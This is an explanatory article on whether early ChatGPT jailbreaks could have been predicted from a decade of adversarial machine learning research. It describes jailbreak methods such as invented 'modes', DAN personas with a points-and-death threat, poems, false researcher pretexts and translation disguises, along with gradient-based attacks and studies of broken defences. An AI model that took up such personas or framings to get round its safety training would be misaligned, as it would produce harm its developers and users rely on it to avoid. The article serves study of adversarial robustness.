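# Whether chat-model jailbreaks were predictable from adversarial machine learning

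## Adversarial examples, safety-trained chatbots and what counts as a prediction

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Its best-known finding, from 2013, is that carefully chosen inputs can make an otherwise accurate neural network give absurd answers. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained to refuse harmful requests, and within a day users had found prompts that made it answer some of them. Such prompts soon became known as "jailbreaks". People still disagree about whether the 2013 finding should have led developers to expect jailbreaks. The disagreement is partly about words, since "adversarial example" and "prediction" can each be defined broadly or narrowly, and the answer depends on which definitions are used.

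### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen to make a trained model give a wrong or forbidden output. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a photograph of a tabby cat that a leading image classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a barely visible change to the photograph, the same classifier labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

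Researchers who work on images usually write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the image as a list of pixel values, y its correct label and f the trained model. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The symbol ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε, the perturbation bound, is the limit on that size. Without a bound the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could swap the cat for a real photograph of guacamole and the classifier would be right to change its answer. In the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) also list small rotations and shifts of the image as possible limits, and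 they stress that the right limit depends on the domain.

An attack of this kind changes an image to increase the loss while keeping the model's weights (its internal numbers) fixed, whereas training changes the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images. Both use the gradient, the set of derivatives that gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. A gradient-based attack needs access to the weights to compute it.

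A very simple classifier shows how invisible changes to a picture can change the answer. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Suppose a picture of a cat scores +3, which the standard logistic formula converts into 95% confidence. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one (leaving aside pixels that are already fully black or white). Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 5, from +3 to −2, and confidence in "cat" falls to about 12%.

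In general the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, so a larger picture allows a larger shift with the same change to each pixel. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions to the score mostly cancel out. In this example it would typically move the score by about 0.05, a hundredth of the shift the attack causes, so a developer who tested the classifier on noisy pictures would find nothing wrong with it.

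Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on real data. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits and on 99% of digits altered within a bound of 0.25. That bound is large, but people can still read the altered digits easily. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are nearly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict this, so the example is best taken as proof that small changes can add up, not as a settled explanation of why deep networks fail.

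Goodfellow and colleagues also discussed transfer, the tendency of an attack found on one model to work on another. Models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered image. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives less protection, because an attacker can compute the attack on a substitute model.

Mądry and colleagues told their students that none of this should have been surprising. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on data like the training data. That objective does not account for an adversary, so a model would perform well against one only by luck. Their remedy, adversarial training, changes the objective to minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each image. The developer generates attacks on the current model, trains the model to resist them, and repeats. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial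 training cut one kind of network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but those digits came from the same quick method of attack that the network had trained against. Many published defences have failed a harder test, the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training a large language model, called pretraining, developers give it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and many styles of writing, but it is still a poor assistant. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*: internet text contains few examples of an instruction followed by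 a good answer, and a model that imitates the internet faithfully also reproduces its bias, toxicity and profanity.

Developers therefore add a second stage, fine-tuning, which is further training on much smaller and more carefully chosen material. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model it had described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate the assistant's part. Next, the trainers ranked several answers to the same message, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the trainers would. Finally, the chat model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chat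 model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Safety training is the part of this process that teaches refusal. When trainers rank a polite refusal above a harmful answer, the refusal scores higher, and the model learns to refuse more often. No one writes a rule forbidding a topic into the program. OpenAI did run a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of content, but the refusals users saw in conversation came from the model's learned behavior.

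Fine-tuning mainly changes which answers a model tends to give, and much less what it is able to produce. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier text predictor, and differs from it only by the fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A model less than a hundredth of the size is unlikely to contain more knowledge, so fine-tuning probably helped it make better use of what it had.

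The same holds for harmful knowledge. A model trained on a great deal of chemistry retains that knowledge when it learns to decline certain questions about it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describe RLHF as a way to curb harmful outputs, and add that attackers may later try to "recover or re-enable" the capabilities behind them. Researchers have competing theories about why safety training fails on some inputs and holds on others.

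### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to speak as a character or "mode" that lacks the usual rules. Prompt injection, by contrast, is text from an untrusted source that overrides the instructions an application gave its model.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" about eleven weeks before ChatGPT appeared. At that time, companies were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own fixed instruction to whatever text a user supplied. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) gave the example of a translation service. If the text to be translated contains an instruction, the model may follow that instruction instead of translating it. He compared this to SQL injection, an old flaw in which a database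 treats data typed into a form as a command and runs it.

On 4 December 2022, four days after the launch, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) described the tricks people were using on ChatGPT as "subtly different from prompt injection". Prompt injection works against systems that join trusted and untrusted text. ChatGPT's refusals came from fine-tuning, and users were getting round them with no third party involved. Many writers ignored the distinction, and Willison (2024) was still correcting them more than a year later.

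Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction based on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the forbidden output and has no need to hide the attempt. In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the user is honest, as when someone's automated assistant opens an email that contains hidden commands. The two can overlap, since the injected text may itself be a jailbreak, but they are evidence of different weaknesses. The attack on the translation service did not have to overcome a refusal. It showed that a language model could not reliably separate instructions from data, and a developer could have known that in September 2022 without knowing whether safety training would hold.

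Jailbreaks also fit awkwardly into the formula for images. A jailbreak can be described as an input that maximises some measure of harm, but there is no perturbation bound, because a user may type anything at any length. In the set-up of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker controls everything except the earlier conversation and the markers between turns. The loss is also hard to write down. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for a bomb, and 0 otherwise. The threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change, is different too. The standard image attacker wants a wrong label, knows the weights and may alter every pixel slightly, whereas the early ChatGPT user wanted a particular kind of answer, knew nothing about the weights and could write anything.

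Whether a jailbreak is an adversarial example depends on the definition. Goodfellow and colleagues meant small, worst-case changes to examples from a dataset, which excludes a jailbreak written as a paragraph of fiction. Vassilev and colleagues refer in their glossary to inputs that cause "misclassification or misbehavior", which comes much closer to covering it. The broad definition lets researchers discuss both kinds of failure in one vocabulary. It cannot settle whether anyone foresaw jailbreaks, because the field widened the definition afterwards, so it is not evidence of what researchers expected before.

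### What counts as a prediction

A forecast of jailbreaks could be right about four things: existence, form, ease and persistence. Existence means that some input will get round the safety training. Form is what such inputs look like, such as strings of gibberish found by gradient search or ordinary requests for a story. Ease is who can find them and how fast, which could range from a specialist working for a month with the model's weights to any member of the public in an evening. Persistence is whether patches stop the attacks or users keep finding new ones.

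A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about the rest. The argument of Mądry and colleagues applies quite naturally to chat models, since fine-tuning on the conversations that trainers happened to write is also training for the typical case. But it supports only the claim that jailbreaks would exist. A researcher could accept it fully and still expect that only experts would ever break a chatbot. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning but long experience of online forums might have guessed that users would persuade a chatbot to break its rules within a day, but also have supposed that one good patch would end the problem.

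The four predictions also call for different actions. Knowing only that jailbreaks will exist gives a company little reason to change a launch, because almost all software has flaws. If a red team (a group organised to make a system fail before others do) knew what form jailbreaks would take, it would know what to try. How easy they will be matters when deciding whether to open the product to everyone at once, and how long they will persist matters when deciding whether to plan for years of repairs.

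People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. This hindsight bias makes past forecasts look better than they were. A reader who has seen role-play jailbreaks will find hints of them in old papers that few people read that way at the time. The best protection is to judge a work by what it stated before 30 November 2022, and to ask what a developer who took it seriously would have done differently.

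The other error is to credit a forecast that fits every outcome, such as the claim that all neural networks have adversarial examples. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day by asking for fiction, but the claim would also have been true if ChatGPT had withstood the public for a year and then fallen to a string of symbols computed from stolen weights. The speed and manner of the failure are therefore hardly evidence for the claim. By contrast, if a forecaster had put a 90% chance on ordinary users breaking the chatbot within a week, when most experts said 30%, the outcome would favour that forecaster over the experts by three to one. If ChatGPT had held out for the week, the outcome would have favoured the experts by seven to one.

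## The first public jailbreaks of ChatGPT

### The first week

Users began posting ChatGPT jailbreaks on Twitter the day it launched, and within days the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered them in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022). He wrote that people had found several methods by the end of the first day. On 1 December, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Chatbot Can Explain Code and Write Sitcom Scripts* carried a report that ChatGPT would give out dangerous information if users asked it to pretend to be a film character or to write a script about how AI models should not respond.

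In some of Mowshowitz's examples, the user told the model that it was in an invented mode, such as "Filter Improvement Mode", which supposedly made it answer forbidden questions directly. In others, the user asked it to play a part. Both count as role-play jailbreaks. Requests for fiction are a borderline case. When the model writes a story about a villain, it writes the villain's words as the author, and the user need not claim that the model's rules have changed.

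Several users changed only the form of the answer, asking for a poem or for text in the cutesy online spelling known as "UwU", and the model gave the forbidden material in that style. Others falsely said they were testing how language models handle controversial topics, running a thought experiment, or collecting "negative examples" to help make models safer. One request for negative examples produced a list of more ways around the safeguards. These pretences were mostly about the user, who posed as a researcher, while the model could remain an assistant. A few people offered no pretext and politely insisted.

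"Persona jailbreak" is too narrow a name for that week's jailbreaks. It fits the prompts that used invented modes or acting, and some of those that used fiction. Anyone who attributes jailbreaks to the model's readiness to take on a character still has to explain why a poem worked.

One of Mowshowitz's readers described the tricks more broadly, saying that nearly all of them add a level of indirection. The user sets some other task, such as writing a scene or giving an example, and the answer comes as part of it. This description covers the poems, thought experiments and personas, but not insistence or repeated attempts. Another reader found that pressing the "try again" button was often enough. ChatGPT picked its words partly at random, so it could refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

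The safeguards stopped some attempts. Mowshowitz recorded that ChatGPT refused a user who wanted information "to ensure the accuracy of my novel". For Vice's *OpenAI’s New Chatbot Will Tell You How to Shoplift And Make Explosives*, a reporter requested a conversation in which a villain asks a superintelligent AI how best to shoplift. ChatGPT wrote the conversation, but had the fictional AI decline to help. Benjamin Wittes, who writes for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, tried to get ChatGPT to write antisemitic text and reported on 10 December that it seemed "remarkably resistant". He and his co-authors later got the material with what they called relative ease.

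Willison made a game of this resistance. A player began by asking for ideas for crimes, received a refusal, and then had to get the model to comply. The refusal made the game harder because ChatGPT used earlier messages as context for its next reply. That context could also help the player later. Once the model had produced a few ideas, Willison could ask for worse ones and get them. He thought the game worked only because OpenAI had put real effort into its safeguards, yet he found jailbreaking "pretty easy the moment you apply human imagination to the problem".

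### What still worked after five days

On 5 December a blogger retested the published tricks to see which still worked. For most of the tests in *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), the blogger asked for instructions on hotwiring a car, which ChatGPT refused to give when asked directly.

On 4 December, a short instruction to switch to an unsafe mode worked. A day later, ChatGPT replied that it could not enter any mode other than its default one. The longer "Filter Improvement Mode" text still worked, so if OpenAI had made a fix, it had blocked one wording but not the underlying idea. Poems, raps, dialogues, computer code and "UwU" spelling also still worked, though not every time. So did reminding the model, after a refusal, of the task it had supposedly agreed to. Telling it to ignore its content filter worked only after three prompts that included such reminders, and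 the blogger credited the reminders.

The blogger also tested the claim behind one popular trick, that a deliberately false statement would lure the model into correcting it with forbidden facts. The blogger compared three versions of the same conversation, and the false statement seemed to add nothing, since a user who already knew the right technical term could get the same information by asking directly. Some early jailbreaks may have contained many unnecessary parts like this, because people shared whatever had worked and seldom removed parts to see which ones mattered.

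One person tried each method a few times on a model with partly random output, so a trick that failed on 5 December could have failed because of a new safeguard or by chance. The evidence that several kinds of attack persisted is more reliable, since a success shows that the method still worked.

### DAN and its successors

The best-known jailbreak came two weeks after the launch. A Reddit user called walkerspider told ChatGPT to pretend to be "DAN" (short for "do anything now"), a persona free of the usual rules. The user also told it to answer each question twice, once as itself and once as DAN. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) identified walkerspider as Walker, a 22-year-old college student, and gave the title of his December post as "DAN is my new friend".

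Sources disagree about who wrote the first DAN prompt. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits another user, Seabout, with the first guide to DAN, on 15 December. But the text it attributes to Seabout opens with the same words as the prompt the Post attributes to Walker, so one of them was probably passing on the other's work. A screenshot from Walker in Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* suggests that he was the source, because it shows the model answering as DAN that the date is 14 December 2022.

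That date was probably right, although Kotaku thought ChatGPT had made it up because it had no access to the internet. The blogger who retested the early tricks had also got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions that preceded each conversation, and they included the current date. ChatGPT could have copied the day from there and made up only the time. Know Your Meme dates the first revision, DAN 2.0, to 16 December, which places Walker's post between the 14th and the 16th.

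Users revised the prompt because the original soon stopped working reliably. Within days, the Post reported, ChatGPT was refusing some questions even when it answered as DAN. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and published the result under a new number. They noticed that certain words in their prompts, such as "inappropriate", tended to make the model drop the character. Later they found that asking it to "pretend" was no longer enough. DAN 3.0 followed on 9 January 2023. DAN 5.0, on 4 February, added a game in which the persona lost points for each refusal and would "die" when it had none left. Many users reported that this threat worked, although they had no power to carry it out.

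By 7 February there were DAN 6.0 and SAM, or "simple DAN", which according to Futurism needed a prompt only a few lines long. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described the contest as something like an arms race. Its reporters found that ChatGPT would now take on the role of DAN and still refuse, saying that it would not be excessively harmful "even as DAN". Kotaku reported that users could sometimes get rule-breaking answers without the persona, simply by asking for them. Adopting a character and giving a forbidden answer could therefore each occur without the other.

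OpenAI's response to the jailbreaks is harder to document. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Post in December that OpenAI was updating the model weekly, but the company declined to comment on DAN. Users inferred individual fixes from prompts that had stopped working.

Much of what DAN produced was mild, such as speculation about who killed President Kennedy and claims that world leaders were lizards. Other answers endorsed violence or gave advice on hurting people. The mild answers also matter to whether anyone could have foreseen jailbreaks, because in each case the model did something that OpenAI had trained it to avoid. They are little evidence of how much harm a determined criminal could have done.

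### The people who wrote them

*Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that Walker, an electrical engineering student, spent about an hour and a half testing his prompt. He got the idea from a Reddit forum where people were already making ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". Others had built openly "evil" versions, but he wanted a neutral one, partly because he thought the restrictions blocked things they should have allowed. David Blunk, who made DAN 3.0, mentioned that breaking things was fun. SessionGloomy, the Reddit user who made DAN 5.0, wanted to see whether it was possible and whether the post would be more popular than those of rival DAN makers.

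The first jailbreaks needed no special access. ChatGPT was free to anyone who signed up, and Willison thought it by far the most accessible tool of its type that he had seen. An attacker could type a message, read the reply and try different wording. Users then shared working prompts on forums, where others could build on them or copy them without understanding them.

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built a website called Jailbreak Chat. He posted prompts that he had written or found on Reddit and elsewhere, and visitors added their own and voted on how well each one performed (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). The votes gave jailbreakers a crude way to compare prompts, which they had lacked in the first week after ChatGPT's release.

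Metz's April 2023 article describes a wider group of attackers, including technology workers and university professors. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. OpenAI said it encouraged people to test the limits of its models but would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept trying to get material that broke its rules. By then it had released GPT-4, a stronger model with tighter restrictions. A prompt on Jailbreak Chat that cast the model as an evil confidant worked on GPT-4 only occasionally. Another, which disguised the request as a translation job, could still get instructions for making a weapon.

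### The first year in numbers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest early survey of these prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly with one another.

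The counts support the impression that amateurs produced most of the jailbreaks. Of the 803 user accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) shared only one, but 28 kept sharing them for over 100 days and averaged nine prompts each.

Shen and colleagues grouped prompts that could be turned into one another by changing relatively few characters. This gave 131 families, most of them tiny, and they studied the 11 largest in detail. The earliest and most widespread family contained DAN and its near copies. Other families relied on a claim that a "developer mode" was on, a fictional setting, or a well-behaved character paired with a second one who always contradicted it. The researchers also found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to innocent requests for games and stories, which makes it difficult to block the jailbreaks without blocking those requests too.

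Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each large family and combined them with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted. They counted a success when the model answered the question. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with an average one. The first figure is high because the list included subjects that the model seldom refused, such as political lobbying. The effect of the prompts is clearer on questions about illegal activity. The model answered 5% of those without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and all of them with the best one.

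Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. That is a measure of how long people kept it in circulation, and does not prove that it worked throughout. Tests on dated versions of GPT-3.5 are more informative:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success, large families | Best single prompt, large families |
|---|---|---|
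| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Publicly known jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them failed in November. The November model refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the old jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had trained the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognize the jailbreak prompts themselves. Misspelling a tenth of the words brought the highest success rate back up to 86%.

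The survey is a poor guide to the first week, however. It contains fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022, and its earliest DAN-family prompt dates from 8 January, more than three weeks after Walker's post. It also consists of finished texts that people could copy and paste, so it leaves out anyone who persuaded the model over several messages, as Willison did. The blog posts and news reports are better evidence for the early days, although they mostly record successes and nobody knows how many attempts failed.

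### Five features to explain

Anyone who claims to have predicted these attacks has to account for five features. The attacks were readable text, and a person could usually tell what the writer was trying to do. The people who wrote them had no access to the model's weights and had to learn from its replies. The attacks had no perturbation bound. SAM was a few lines long, while the prompts in one large family averaged 1,122 tokens. Most of these writers were amateurs, and they took many of their ideas from one another. The first attacks also succeeded within hours. People still dispute whether that speed surprised OpenAI, particularly because Anthropic, a rival developer, had already described role-play attacks on a model of its own.

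## The view that a decade of adversarial examples predicted them

Nicholas Carlini spent years breaking other people's defences for image classifiers. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he told an audience of AI alignment researchers that jailbreaks reminded him of the problem his own field had been stuck on. In both cases a model behaves well on ordinary inputs, but its developers need it to behave well on the worst input an opponent can find. He gave the talk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it is hindsight and not a forecast. Much of his evidence was older than ChatGPT, however, and anyone could have used it to make this argument in November 2022:

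1. Researchers had found adversarial examples for every kind of neural network they had seriously attacked.
2. Nearly every published defence failed once someone designed an attack for it, and the few that survived gave only partial protection.
3. A chat model is a neural network, and its refusals are learned behavior.
4. Its developers should therefore have expected some inputs to defeat the refusals.

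### Every network tested

Spammers were evading machine learning well before deep neural networks became popular. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a talk on the field's first twenty years, dates the research to 2004 and gives a simple example. A spam filter gives each word in a message a weight and adds up the weights, and any positive total counts as spam. An investment advert scores +6. The spammer replaces letters with numerals in two of the words, so the filter no longer recognizes them and the score falls to +3. The spammer then adds "campus", which has a weight of −4 because the filter associates it with honest mail. The score is now −1 and the message gets through, although a person would read it almost exactly as before.

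Some researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist attacks. Biggio quotes a 2013 paper on software that detects malicious PDF files. The paper's most aggressive attack got half of the malicious files past a linear classifier but only 0.025% past a nonlinear one, and the paper gives no rigorous explanation for the difference.

The most likely explanation is that their attack was weak. In the same year Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), which treated evasion as an optimisation problem. Their program followed the gradient of the classifier's score until the classifier labelled a malicious file legitimate. It worked on neural networks and on support vector machines, then a popular kind of nonlinear classifier. They also considered an attacker who had to work through a substitute model. A year later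 a follow-up to the hopeful PDF paper, by the same researchers, used this method to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They tested small networks that read handwritten digits, AlexNet (the best-known photo classifier of the time) and a network with about a billion weights. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. Wojciech Zaremba and his co-author Ilya Sutskever later helped found OpenAI.

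Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of digits that people could hardly read them, but the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. A second network also misclassified between 2% and 87% of the adversarially altered digits, depending on the pair of networks.

Over the next few years, researchers found similar attacks on face recognition, road-sign recognition and speech transcription. Biggio and Roli, in an earlier survey also called *Wild Patterns* (2017), noted that even decision trees and random forests, which have no gradient, could be attacked through a substitute model that has one. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) reported that systems trained by unsupervised or reinforcement learning seemed to have a similar weakness, but that researchers had studied them much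 less. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach ChatGPT to refuse, so anyone applying the argument to ChatGPT had to extend it beyond the best-studied cases.

### Why the defences failed

Researchers published hundreds of defences, and others retested them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial images. Many of the methods missed adversarial images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked several combinations of defences and found them not significantly stronger than their separate parts.

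Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why so many defences had looked good. They examined nine that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. For example, a defence might clean small changes off every image before the classifier sees it. If the cleaning includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, a standard gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, so it fails and the defence appears strong.

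The attacker can get round this quite easily. A cleaned image is almost the same as the original, so the attacker runs the cleaning program as usual but computes the gradient as if it had changed nothing. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but good enough if the attacker takes many small steps. When a defence relies on randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used methods like these to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the seven had been tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and their accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%.

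Better testing did not solve this problem. By 2020 nearly everyone who proposed a defence tried an adaptive attack on it, which almost no one had done in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had survived their authors' own adaptive attacks, and got round every one. Most added no protection, and the attackers needed no new techniques. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out how their own might fail.

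Tramèr and colleagues chose those thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they reported on every defence they chose, so they did not leave out any that survived. Croce and Hein (2020) found a similar pattern in a broader retest, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran AutoAttack, an automatic set of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two models were less robust than originally reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10%. AutoAttack was not tailored to any of these defences, so it probably missed some weaknesses.

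Carlini's talk includes a more recent example, a defence published at a top computer security conference. When he ran the paper's own attack on the defence, the classifier became more accurate, although an attack should make it less accurate. He changed one character in the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

### The defences that survived

Adversarial training did better than most other defences. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims Mądry and his co-authors had made for it, but those claims were modest. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, the adversarially trained network classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A comparable undefended network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly and almost none of the altered ones.

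Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models published from 2018 to 2024. Their accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 53%, and the best reached 75%. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right and the most robust model gets 93.6%, so robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat. If the 47% and 75% figures are roughly comparable, six years added 28 percentage points, even though the task is easy for a small child and the attacker could barely change the images.

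However, the slowdown was less obvious at the time. Carlini said the trend up to 2020 had made him fairly optimistic, because robust accuracy was rising in a roughly straight line. If the trend had continued, the best model would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk, but accuracy levelled off. A researcher in November 2022 had good reason to doubt any new defence, but could not yet see how long the problem would last.

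*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that the benchmark made the problem look worse than it was. AutoAttack's changes to images were so strong that simple detectors could catch nearly all of them, so few attacks would succeed in practice. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that attackers who try to evade them can succeed. The paper was right that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not measure the danger to any real product.

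A few defences come with a proof that no change within the perturbation bound can alter the answer. Athalye and colleagues left two of these out of their study, and Croce and Hein noted that on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations such defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training. These defences would have been little help to OpenAI, since jailbreaks have no perturbation bound.

This leaves a developer with evidence from failed attacks, such as a red team finding no vulnerabilities. That evidence is weaker than it may seem. As Biggio pointed out, a better attack may still succeed, so testing can set only an upper limit on a model's robustness.

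### From images to text

Text is harder to attack by gradient than images are, because an attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but cannot change a word by 1%. Early work on text got round this in different ways, and some of the resulting attacks were readable. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, took passages that models had to answer questions about and added a sentence that resembled the question but left the correct answer unchanged. The average score across sixteen published models fell from 75% to 36%. People had corrected the added sentences into grammatical English, which makes this attack more like a jailbreak than many later ones.

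The following year, a method called HotFlip used gradients again. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so an attacker can use the gradient to estimate how much each possible replacement would help, even though a token can't be partly replaced. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) built on this method to find short strings, which they called triggers, that would cause the same failure when added to almost any input.

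On a model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, a trigger of three unrelated words reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%. Other models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adding a single word, such as "nobody", made them wrong about nearly every pair in which the second sentence did follow from the first. The models had learned a shortcut from their training data, where that word usually appeared in sentences that contradicted the first one. So although a program had found the triggers, some of them exploited patterns in the data that a person could understand afterwards.

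The experiment closest to a jailbreak was on GPT-2, a text predictor that OpenAI had released earlier that year. Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty short racist statements and searched for a six-token string that would make the smallest public version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, more likely to produce text like them. They generated 100 samples with the resulting string, which was nonsensical, and read them all. They judged 98% to be about race, offensive or both, and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement. To check whether the string was only raising the subject of race, they tried one of its words alone, and 2% of the samples were explicitly racist.

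The same string also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times the size, which Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search. Of the larger model's outputs, 58% were explicitly racist, and the writing was more fluent. They pointed out that someone with access to a model's weights could find a trigger and share it with people who lacked that access and expertise. That scenario is the closest parallel in these early experiments to DAN, a prompt that a few people wrote and many users copied.

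Unlike ChatGPT, however, GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome a refusal. GPT-2 had been trained on internet text that included racist material, and the trigger made it much more likely to produce similar material. The experiment shows that a short input can push a language model towards text it would otherwise rarely produce. Wallace and colleagues could not use GPT-2 to test whether training a model to refuse would have blocked the trigger.

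They did expect the form of the attacks to change, and proposed looking for grammatical triggers, which would be harder to notice. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, attributes the gibberish to the way the search updates each token separately, and says that Song and colleagues improved on this in 2021 by generating whole triggers at once. So some researchers were already working towards readable attacks before ChatGPT, though they still expected a program to write them.

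### Warnings about language models

A few researchers connected this work to large language models before the launch. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness to adversaries among the field's main open problems. It called for research beyond tiny changes to pixels, on attacks that people can see and kinds of attack that the defender has not anticipated. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-wrote it. The paper correctly predicted that attacks would go beyond the perturbation bound and that defenders would struggle to keep up. But its examples of systems at risk included detectors for malware and intruders, and developers would have had to work out for themselves what the warning meant for a chatbot.

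In the same year, a large group at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report on models that companies train once and then adapt for many products. It warned that such a model could become a single point of failure, because an attack on it might also work on everything built from it. This was a good reason to expect one jailbreak to affect many users and products, but it gave little idea of what the jailbreak would look like.

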